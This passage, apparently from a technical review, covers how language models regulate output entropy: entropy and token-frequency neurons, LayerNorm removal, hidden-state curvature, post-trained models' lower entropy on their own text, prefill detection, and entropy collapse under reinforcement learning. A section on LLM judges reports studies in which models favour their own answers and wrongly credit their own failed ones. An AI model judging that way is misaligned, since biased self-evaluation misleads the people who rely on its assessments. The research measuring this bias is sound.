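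Repetition can activate entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. On the second pass the model can copy from the first, so its entropy drops sharply. One entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, became more active at the same time. When the researchers capped its activation at the first-pass average, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident.

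The signal comes at least partly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activation close to its first-pass level.

Limiting confidence in this way slightly increases the loss when the model is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In the table, rescaling raises A's surprise from 0.36 to 0.58 nats and lowers C's from 2.30 to 1.75. Stolfo and colleagues saw the same tradeoff on ordinary web text. When they capped the activity of neuron 2378, which weakened the limit on confidence, the loss fell slightly on correct predictions but rose sharply on some wrong ones.

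### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by rescaling, they should have no effect in a model without LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models of four sizes in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). One LayerNorm at a time, they replaced the divisor, which varies from token to token, with a fixed average, and they fine-tuned the model throughout so that it could adapt. As a control, they fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm for the same number of steps.

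In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their average activations cut entropy by over 3%, while loss changed by 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed. The neurons there still had large output vectors pointing in directions that hardly affect the logits, but they could no longer influence the output.

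Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabled entropy neurons probably explain only part of this, since a 3% reduction in entropy is about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the total drop. In GPT-2 Small, disabling three entropy neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

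The results for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four, don't fit this pattern. Its entropy was 2.38 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.40 for the original and 2.36 for the control, so fine-tuning alone could explain the drop. Baroni and colleagues also report that removing the top three entropy neurons from the original XL model had the opposite effect from removing them in smaller models. The importance of these neurons may therefore vary considerably even within one model family.

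### Do entropy neurons restrain copying?

Induction heads activate an entropy neuron, which reduces confidence in the copied token, so entropy neurons might make models less likely to copy from their context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), using prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" is copied from the context, "France" comes from what the model learned in training, and some answers are neither.

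The researchers set the selected entropy neurons to their average activations and counted how many answers changed to copies. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of equally many last-layer neurons:

| Model | "Neither" answers that became copies | Same, random neurons | Learned answers that became copies | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
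| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. Their evidence comes mostly from prompts where the model's original answer was neither copied nor learned. On these prompts, four of the five models copied more often after the intervention. Only Mistral-7B clearly shifted from learned answers to copies. The effects are also small overall, as the type of answer changed for only 0.1% to 1% of prompts, depending on the model.

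Rescaling alone probably can't explain even these changes, because the experiment used greedy decoding, and multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The selected neurons therefore probably also affect the logits of particular tokens. They may also be a somewhat different kind of neuron from those in GPT-2. Tighidet and colleagues did not require a large output vector, because the candidates in Llama-3-8B had smaller output vectors than other neurons.

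### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives little indication of what comes next, a model can reasonably fall back on predicting each token about as often as it occurs in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues found this tendency in Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data. Its predictions tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies when their entropy was higher.

They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from those frequencies, and named them token frequency neurons. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They act on the logits directly rather than through LayerNorm. Because they affect common and rare tokens differently, they can change the tokens' ranking.

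To test this, the researchers set each neuron to its average activation, then restored the part of the logits that varies with log frequency. For five selected neurons, restoring this part removed much of the effect on loss.

When one of these neurons is more active, Pythia's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies and their entropy rises. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The researchers' explanation is that Pythia tends to predict common tokens too often, so lowering their probability brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

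Less is known about what activates token frequency neurons. They affect entropy during repetition more than randomly chosen neurons do, so they may respond to some of the same information as entropy neurons.

### Trajectory curvature

As a model reads a text, its hidden states at a given layer trace a path through space, with one point per token. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) studies whether the model is less certain when this path bends sharply.

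If x(k) is the hidden state at token k, the step to the next token is

v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k)

The curvature at that point is the angle between two successive steps:

c(k) = arccos[ v(k) · v(k+1) / (|v(k)| |v(k+1)|) ]

A path through (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) has an angle of 0°, while a path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) has an angle of 90°. Contextual curvature is the average of the three most recent angles.

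The idea comes from research on vision, which suggests that the brain transforms a sequence of images into a straighter path, making the next image easier to predict. If language models do something similar, they should predict more confidently when the path is straighter.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, higher curvature went with higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. The relationship was strongest in the middle layers, where the paths were straightest. In Pythia, it was weak at the start of training and strengthened sharply about 0.7% of the way through, as the paths in the early and middle layers straightened.

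King and colleagues then changed hidden states in a middle layer to see whether curvature affects entropy. Each change was one fifth as long as the step to the next token. They tried 300 changes at each token and compared five ways of choosing the direction:

| Directions allowed | Did entropy rise and fall with curvature? |
|---|---|
| Any direction | Not reliably |
| A random two-dimensional subspace | Not reliably |
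| The two directions in which hidden states vary most across texts | Not reliably |
| The two main directions of this text's own steps | Yes |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, most strongly |

The third row rules out that any direction with a lot of natural variation would have the same effect. The researchers also adjusted for differences in how much each method changed curvature. But the experiment doesn't fully separate curvature from content. Moving a hidden state along the most recent steps can also strengthen or weaken what the latest tokens contributed to it, and entropy might respond to that instead of to curvature.

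The result also depends on the layer. In late layers of Pythia, changes that increased curvature within the plane of the two most recent steps lowered entropy instead of raising it. Those changes also scrambled the order of the predicted tokens, which suggests they disrupted the prediction more generally.

As a further test, King and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 100 million tokens, adding a penalty for curvature in layers 7 and 8 to the usual loss. The penalty produced straighter paths and slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets. Rewarding curvature instead raised entropy on two of the three. Validation loss was similar in every case.

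The entropy comparison used only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction under both the penalty and the reward, so the average effect across all sentences may be even smaller. The researchers did not test whether the lower entropy came with better calibration. They also did not apply the penalty during reinforcement learning, where the relevant version for keeping entropy up would be a reward for curvature.

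### Could surprise act through these mechanisms?

The surprise signal could plausibly affect entropy through entropy neurons, because information from all earlier layers can reach them. Tokens in a repeated passage are mostly unsurprising, so the signal should lower entropy there. However, the strongest example, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small, becomes more active during repetition and raises entropy.

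Two other entropy neurons in the same model fit better. When Stolfo and colleagues capped these neurons' activations during repetition, entropy rose, which suggests that the neurons normally help to lower entropy when text repeats. But the effects were small, and repetition changes many things besides surprise. It is also unclear how far results from GPT-2 Small apply to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which Asvin G. and Lindsey studied surprise. The largest models in these studies of entropy neurons had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

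Token frequency neurons are another possibility, particularly because surprising tokens are often rare words. A shift towards high surprise might move predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, but no one has tested this.

Curvature may also overlap with surprise, since an unexpected token could bend the path sharply. King and colleagues showed that curvature helps predict entropy even after accounting for how common tokens are, but they did not account for surprise. Curvature is a less natural explanation for the effects of steering. Adding the same vector to the hidden state at every position moves the whole path without changing its angles at that layer. The angles could change only if later layers responded differently at different positions, or if the researchers steered only some positions.

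A first test could use the logits from steering runs without disabling anything. Researchers would fit the logits after steering to the logits before:

new logit ≈ s × old logit + f × log frequency + constant

If steering towards high surprise mainly rescales the logits, s would be below 1 and f near zero, as expected from entropy neurons. A substantial f would suggest that token frequency neurons are involved. A poor fit would mean that steering changes which tokens the model predicts in some other way, perhaps because the context now resembles text that is harder to predict.

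The next step would be to steer Llama-3.1-70B again with the divisor in its final normalisation fixed at its value from the run without steering, which prevents rescaling. If steering normally raised entropy by 0.8 nats but raised it by only 0.2 with the divisor fixed, rescaling would account for about three quarters of the effect.

That would not show that entropy neurons are responsible. The steering vectors remain in the hidden state and can make it longer, so the final normalisation could shrink the logits even if no neuron responded. Shrinking the logits raises entropy, so this can't explain why steering towards low surprise reduces it. To test the role of entropy neurons, researchers could leave the normalisation alone and hold these neurons at their activations from the run without steering. If this removed much more of the entropy change than doing the same to random sets of last-layer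 neurons, the steering effect would depend on entropy neurons. Researchers could run the same test on token frequency neurons.

Steering might still activate neurons that ordinary surprise does not. To check, researchers could replace an expected token with a surprising one, as in the substitution test, while holding the neurons that steering activates at the values they had after the expected token. If entropy then rose much less than usual, these neurons would also contribute to the model's response to surprising text.

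## Why post-trained models are least uncertain on their own text

Post-training lowers a model's entropy much more in some contexts than in others. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the output entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at each token of its own chat replies and of C4, a collection of English web text. The median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on the web text, or about 1.02 and 5.7 effective options. The weights were the same, so the difference comes from the input text.

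These texts differ in more than authorship. A reply about vaccines is orderly prose on a subject the prompt has already named, while a web page could be almost anything, and only the replies had chat formatting. The researchers also had five instruct models converse with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that played the user. All five had lower average entropy on the assistant's turns than on the user's turns, but those turns differed in both role and author, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

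A narrower comparison uses different models' answers to the same questions, in the same format:

| Comparison | Result | What differs besides the author |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own replies and web text | Medians of 0.02 and 1.74 nats | Genre, subject and chat formatting |
| Assistant's and user's turns, five models | Lower entropy on the assistant's turns | Role in the conversation |
| Own answers and other models' answers, models of about 70B | Gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats | Wording and content of the answers |

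Asvin G. and Lindsey's headline figure is that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text. This probably describes one of the broader comparisons, because they report it for models of every size, and the smallest models showed almost no difference in the narrower comparison. The gap in nats also can't be converted into a ratio without knowing the baseline entropy. A gap of 0.3 nats is a fourfold difference if entropy on the model's own text is 0.1 nats, but only a 1.3-fold difference if it is 1 nat.

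### Five models, the same questions

Asvin G. and Lindsey collected answers to 20 general questions, such as what causes earthquakes, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four instruct models in the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Llama then processed all the answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and without chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn.

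Two controls suggest that Llama's low entropy on its own answers isn't simply due to those answers being easier to predict. When the base version of Llama processed the same texts, the instruct model's answers no longer stood out. The researchers also tested every pairing of the five models in the assistant format, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model had simply written more predictable text, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

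The base-model control shows that the instruct model's text is not unusually predictable in general. But base Llama wrote none of these answers, so the control does not test whether a base model is more certain on its own text.

### Roles and personas

Chat formatting also affects entropy. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy on text in the assistant's turn, even when another model had written it. This is to be expected, since post-training usually computes its loss only on the assistant's tokens, so it can sharpen predictions most there.

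Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether the own-text effect depends on the assistant character by instructing all five models to act as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. In another experiment, which used only Llama, the model wrote answers under eight personas and then processed each answer under all eight. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern.

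The same network wrote every answer in the eight-persona experiment, yet its entropy rose when it read an answer under a different persona from the one it had used to write it. Its entropy therefore depends on how well a text fits its predictions in the current context, not just on whether the same weights produced the text.

The default assistant's lower entropy is harder to interpret. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that familiarity from training lowers entropy beyond the effect of the text's likelihood. That is plausible, but pirate talk may also allow more wordings than a standard explanation, which would raise entropy even for a model equally practised in both.

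### Size

The researchers repeated the comparison with instruct models of about 2, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters, using two or three models of each size. Models of about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own answers as on those of the five-model set, or slightly higher. With each step up in size, entropy on the models' own answers fell relative to entropy on the five-model set, and at about 70 billion parameters it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower.

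Larger models may be better at recognizing the cues that distinguish their own writing. However, the comparison texts came from models with at least 27 billion parameters, so small models' answers were compared with text from much larger models. A 2-billion-parameter model may write less coherent answers, and incoherent text is harder to predict. That could hide a small model's advantage in predicting its own text. Comparing each model only with others of similar size would help separate these explanations.

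### Training stages

Olmo 3, the openly documented family introduced earlier, makes it possible to follow one model through training. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter version, each on its own answers and on those of the five-model set:

| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference | No clear difference |
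| After SFT | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

SFT and DPO were enough to produce the effect, although both normally train on text the model did not write. The researchers do not specify which line of Olmo 3 they used. For the Think line, for example, which produces long reasoning before its answers, *Olmo 3* reports that the developers generated SFT responses mainly with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, they paired preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

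The Olmo 3 results show that a model can be least uncertain on its own text without on-policy training. Such training might still contribute, because a model's outputs become its own inputs and it could learn to recognise text it has produced and act on that. A model can have low entropy on its own text before reinforcement learning begins, so this is not a sign that reinforcement learning has caused entropy collapse. Policy entropy, which developers measure only on the model's own rollouts, may therefore start low.

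Imitating other models makes a model more certain about its own writing, possibly because SFT gives it strong habits of phrasing in the assistant's turn. Its own answers would mostly follow those habits, while another model's answers would more often lead into contexts where its habits are weaker. DPO could then sharpen the habits, because it trains the model to prefer one response to another and does not require it to match the frequencies in a text collection. In the Olmo 3 experiments, further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the model worse, but the same kind of responses improved it when DPO contrasted them with weaker ones, which suggests that the two methods act differently.

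How much each training stage contributes to the entropy gap between own and other text may differ in other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked the variety of answers through three lines of Olmo 3. Variety fell most steeply during SFT in a line trained on responses from only two teacher models, but during DPO in a line with broader data. The paper measured variety rather than the entropy gap, but the two could depend on training data in similar ways.

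### Choosing a topic

Post-training also narrows the range of topics models write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each from base and instruct Llama at temperature 1. The instruct model had lower topic entropy in all eight categories, naming fewer different topics and giving its most common topic in a larger share of answers.

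The researchers conclude that the instruct model commits to a topic before writing its first token. The samples alone can't show when this happens, because a model that nearly always chooses haggis could select it while processing the prompt or only when it has to name a food.

The researchers next tried to disrupt the choice with a prefill, text that someone else places at the start of a model's answer. Each open prompt had a specific counterpart, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few tokens of the model's most probable answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after either prompt. The model would have begun its answer to the specific prompt this way anyway, but after the open prompt the prefill may conflict with the food it would have chosen. They then sampled ten continuations in each condition and averaged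 entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

In the main text, Asvin G. and Lindsey write that the instruct model had higher entropy when the prefill followed the specific prompt, but in the figure caption they write that entropy was higher after the open prompt in every category. The caption agrees with the abstract, so the sentence in the main text is probably a mistake. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

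If the caption is right, unexpected openings raise entropy, as we would expect from a surprise signal. But the two conditions differed in the prompt as well as in how well the prefill fit it. An explicit request to describe haggis may make the rest of the answer easier to predict, whether or not the model had planned a different answer. In the base model, the open prompt led to lower entropy, which suggests that specific prompts don't always have this effect, though the reason for the reversal is unclear. The researchers propose that the prefill narrows the base model's options after an open prompt. Since the prefill was the same in both conditions, this could explain why the two entropies might be similar, but not why the open prompt's was lower.

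A cleaner test would keep the open prompt fixed and compare a prefill naming the model's usual choice with one naming a food it rarely picks. Measuring entropy token by token would also show how long the effect lasts. Most of the 300 tokens were the model's own continuation, so a few surprising tokens at the start could raise the average much only if their effect persisted.

### Reporting a prefill

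Llama can also report a prefill when asked. In another experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. They asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of a prefill and give a verdict. For the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

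For each token it processes, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers then replaced the stored vectors for the open prompt with those for the matching specific prompt, so the prefill about haggis now agreed with what the model had stored about the request. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

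Swapping in the stored vectors for a different topic could also make Llama falsely report a prefill when it had freely chosen its topic. This worked in all eight categories for at least one timing of the swap, but swapping from the first generated token worked in only five. Some swaps worked even after the answer was complete, just as the analysis began. These late swaps left the answer's hidden states unchanged, so the model must compare the answer with the stored prompt when it produces its report.

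Llama's explanations do not match this comparison. One explanation described the opening as "a bit more poetic" than Llama's usual tone. Style may play some part, but the swaps reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer.

The surprise and entropy directions did not carry the effect of the swap. The researchers showed this by splitting the change the swap made to attention's output at each layer, because the centroids describe hidden states and not stored keys and values.

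The result does not completely rule out surprise, because a network could represent surprise in ways that the averages miss. The experiment also tested only how the swap changes a verdict, so surprise might still contribute when Llama flags an ordinary prefill as suspect.

In an earlier paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey similarly concluded that models distinguish intended from unintended outputs by checking the text against internal traces of what they were going to write.

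Newer models also show a split between reporting a prefill and reacting to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the prefills that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged an unaltered answer. Rewriting a prefill in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. They returned mainly when the prefill argued for the opposite choice. In ordinary continuations, most models almost never mentioned replaced text. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether any of this depends on surprise.

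### Is low surprise enough?

Asvin G. and Lindsey call the lower entropy on a model's own text implicit recognition. A simpler explanation starts from the fact that a model's samples are likely under its own predictions. Suppose model P reads text written by model Q. At each position, P's average surprise is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

Here H(Q) is the entropy of Q's prediction, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much P's prediction differs from Q's. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If both models have an entropy of 0.2 nats and the divergence is 0.3, P's average surprise is 0.2 nats on its own text and 0.5 on Q's, and this difference doesn't depend on P recognizing its own text.

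This calculation concerns surprise, and the own-text effect concerns output entropy. Low surprise could lead to low entropy through the internal signal that steering appears to manipulate. It could also do so without any such signal, as a small made-up example shows. Suppose a model writes "car" 90% of the time and "automobile" 10% of the time. Because training has given it firmer habits after "car", its next prediction has an entropy of 0.2 nats there and 1.0 after "automobile". On its own text, the average is

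0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 nats

If another model writes "automobile" 90% of the time, the first model's average entropy on that text is 0.92 nats. A second model with the opposite habits would have the same gap in reverse, so both would be more certain on their own text without needing to represent who wrote it.

Some evidence suggests that low surprise alone does not explain the low entropy. A base model also assigns high probability to its own samples, but the base checkpoint of Olmo 3 did not have clearly lower entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers. Post-training must therefore add something, perhaps just the firmer habits in the example. The effect of low surprise could also have been hidden if the base model's answers rambled while the other models' answers were polished and easy to follow. In the substitution test on Llama, entropy fell at the start of a chat reply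 even after tokens exactly as surprising as expected, which also suggests that something besides excess surprise affects entropy.

A direct test, which Asvin G. and Lindsey did not run, would compare Llama's entropy on its own text with its entropy on passages by other models that have the same low surprise. The two sets would need to match in subject, format and position, and as closely as possible in the surprise of each token. If the entropy gap disappeared, low surprise would be enough to explain it, but any remaining gap would mean that the model was responding to something else about its own writing.

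### Perplexity, authorship and preference

In related work, researchers ask models to identify their own text or judge its quality. These behaviours are different from having low entropy, but researchers also dispute the role of surprise in them. Most of the papers use perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b to be better or worse at identifying their own summaries and measured how much the models' preference for those summaries changed. The more accurately a model identified its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

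Low perplexity could explain why models prefer their own answers, even if they don't recognise them as their own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compares models' verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with human verdicts. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers, and four of the six in the main analysis did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six favoured an answer about equally whether or not they had written it. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but its perplexities were unavailable, so the study could not test the explanation on that model.

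*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) later found that perplexity does not fully explain why judges favor their own answers. It compares how often judges wrongly credit their own failed answers with how often they wrongly credit those of other models. Even among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. When judges identified a programming answer as their own, the ratio was 1.88, compared with 0.72 when they did not.

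That last contrast could arise without real recognition, because models tend to identify good writing as their own. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, had models choose which of two answers they had written and, separately, which was better. The two sets of choices were closely correlated. Models identified their own text very accurately when the other answer came from a weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. A judge that overrates a wrong answer may therefore also identify it as its own. Models still seem to have some ability to recognize their own text after allowing for quality. In the two-answer format, the fitted accuracy against equally capable models was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations.

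Self-preference is also weak evidence about the effects of low surprise, because many models do not show it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' and 3 were close to neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four prominent studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty.

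There is stronger evidence that low surprise is not the main cue when models explicitly claim to have written a text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that the model's own continuations of documents had lower perplexity than the human originals in 99% of pairs. A model relying on perplexity would have identified its own text in nearly all of these pairs. But the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices was never above 0.16 in any of their comparisons, and the base model failed the task.

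G. found a more specific counterexample in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model had very low entropy on famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, but assigned almost no probability to having written them. It assigned about as much probability to having written the base model's one-sentence summaries as its own. Its answers thus seem to reflect whether it could plausibly have written a text more than who actually wrote it.

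A relative measure of entropy works better. G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare, and then asked it, as the default assistant, whether it had written them. For each character, G. measured how much higher the model's entropy was when it read the text as the assistant than when it read the same text in character. The larger this gap, the less often the assistant said it had written the text, with a correlation of −0.81. This comparison could also account for memorised passages, which are easy to predict under almost any persona, so their low entropy is weak evidence of which persona wrote them.

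The same formula failed when Llama judged authorship as a distinctive character, such as the pirate. In those cases, the best predictor of its judgment was how much lower its entropy was in character than as the assistant, regardless of who had written the text. G. suggests that Llama may be comparing two hypotheses, with the assistant as the standard alternative, but has not found a circuit that does this.

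Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that low entropy and explicit reports of authorship rely on different mechanisms, which would reconcile Wataoka and colleagues' results with those of Ackerman and Panickssery. The prefill experiment supports this separation, but explicit reports may themselves rely on more than one mechanism. Information outside the surprise and entropy directions changed the prefill verdicts, whereas steering along an entropy direction moved Llama's claims about who wrote a summary across almost their entire range. Detecting a prefill requires comparing an answer with its prompt, but a model shown a summary out of context has no stored intention to compare it with.

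## Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Post-training can make a model very certain about its own text before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning usually lowers its entropy further. An update lowers entropy when it moves probability towards tokens that were already likely. This is common because a pretrained model's more likely answers are also more often correct, so they receive more of the rewards. GRPO's clipping rule also tends to lower entropy, even when the rewards are random. Researchers disagree about whether correct or incorrect answers contribute more to the drop, and about how well the theory predicts entropy in real training runs.

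### How one update changes entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the change in entropy with a short formula, which they adapted from a derivation by Jiacai Liu. It considers a single context, in which the model gives token v the logit z(v) and the probability p(v). An update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(v). Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on a softmax, so only the difference from the average change matters:

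Δp(v) ≈ p(v) × [Δz(v) − average Δz]

The average weights each token by its probability. The change in entropy is then

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp(v) ln p(v)

(Differentiating −p ln p also gives a term −Δp(v) for each token, but these terms add up to zero because the probabilities still total 1.) Substituting the first line into the second gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the logits of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones. In terms of surprise, the formula becomes

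ΔH ≈ Σ p(v) × [S(v) − H] × Δz(v)

Each token's contribution to the change in entropy is its probability times its excess surprise (its surprise minus the entropy) times the change in its logit. When only one logit changes, this gives Luo and colleagues' result that raising a token's logit increases entropy if the token's surprise is above the entropy.

How the logits change depends on the training method. The simplest case is the natural policy gradient, which limits each step by how far it moves the output distribution, not by how far it moves the weights. It changes each logit by the step size η times the token's advantage A(v), so

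ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A)

In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose only token A earns a reward, so its advantage is 1 and the others' are zero. The sum has one nonzero term, 0.7 × (−0.445), and entropy falls by about 0.31 times the step size. If only token C earns a reward, the term is 0.1 × 1.50, and entropy rises by about 0.15 times the step size. Subtracting the same baseline from all three advantages does not change either result. With a step size of 0.1, the exact changes in entropy are −0.0315 and +0.0151 nats, so the approximation is close.

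Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it is slow to compute. Under the ordinary policy gradient, unlikely tokens have less influence because the model seldom samples them. On average each logit changes by η p(v) [A(v) − average A], the form that *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives for GRPO. In the example, this makes the changes smaller but leaves their signs the same:

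| Only token rewarded | Entropy change, natural gradient | Entropy change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.7) | −0.31η | −0.10η |
| B (0.2) | +0.16η | +0.07η |
| C (0.1) | +0.15η | +0.03η |

The surprise (or "surprisal") in these formulas is calculated from the output probabilities and is not an internal signal. In training, it determines how a weight change affects the entropy of the prediction the token came from, whereas in Asvin G. and Lindsey's substitution test, it affected the next prediction while the weights stayed fixed.

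The derivation assumes that every context has its own logits. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update for one also changes the predictions in others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the relationship is much more complex for transformers. Even so, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which a first-order estimate closely tracked the exact change in entropy.

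### Likely and unlikely tokens

The formula gives four cases, depending on how likely a token is and whether its advantage is positive or negative:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

For the natural gradient, a token counts as likely if its surprise is below the entropy. In the example this means a probability above 0.45, so only token A qualifies. The boundary differs somewhat for the ordinary gradient.

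Penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy because most of the probability it loses goes to tokens that were already more likely. If training lowers token C's logit, seven ninths of the probability C loses goes to A. Penalising A raises entropy, because the probability it loses goes to B and C.

Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy only temporarily. If training kept rewarding C, entropy would rise to 0.99 nats, when C's probability reached about 37%, and then fall as that probability approached 100%. Consistently rewarding any single continuation therefore eventually leads to low entropy, however unlikely that continuation was at first.

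Whether entropy falls overall depends on which cases dominate. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that it stayed positive throughout. It was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and was larger for easy problems than for hard ones. On an easy problem, the model's most likely answers are usually right, so rewards reinforce what it would have written anyway. On a hard problem, a likely answer has less of an advantage over an unlikely one.

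### Entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They added nothing to the training objective to protect entropy. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run, then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

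A simple curve described the relationship between accuracy R and policy entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and type of task. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, accuracy under this formula falls linearly as the number of options rises. With made-up values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy would be 31% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 47% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the highest accuracy possible under the formula, and the model is already close to it when entropy reaches 0.1.

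When fitted to only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so the researchers suggest that small models could help predict how well larger ones will do.

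Cui and colleagues describe the relationship as trading entropy for performance, but the curve's good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve with two adjustable constants could fit them even if training affected each separately. Cui and colleagues also say the relationship may not be universal, because other studies with different models or off-policy data found different entropy patterns.

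Two experiments show that the apparent ceiling depends on the training method. When Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, a 32-billion-parameter model kept far more entropy and its average benchmark score rose from 45.8 to 52.2. Jin and colleagues added an objective term that held entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, still rose during training, to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for standard GRPO.

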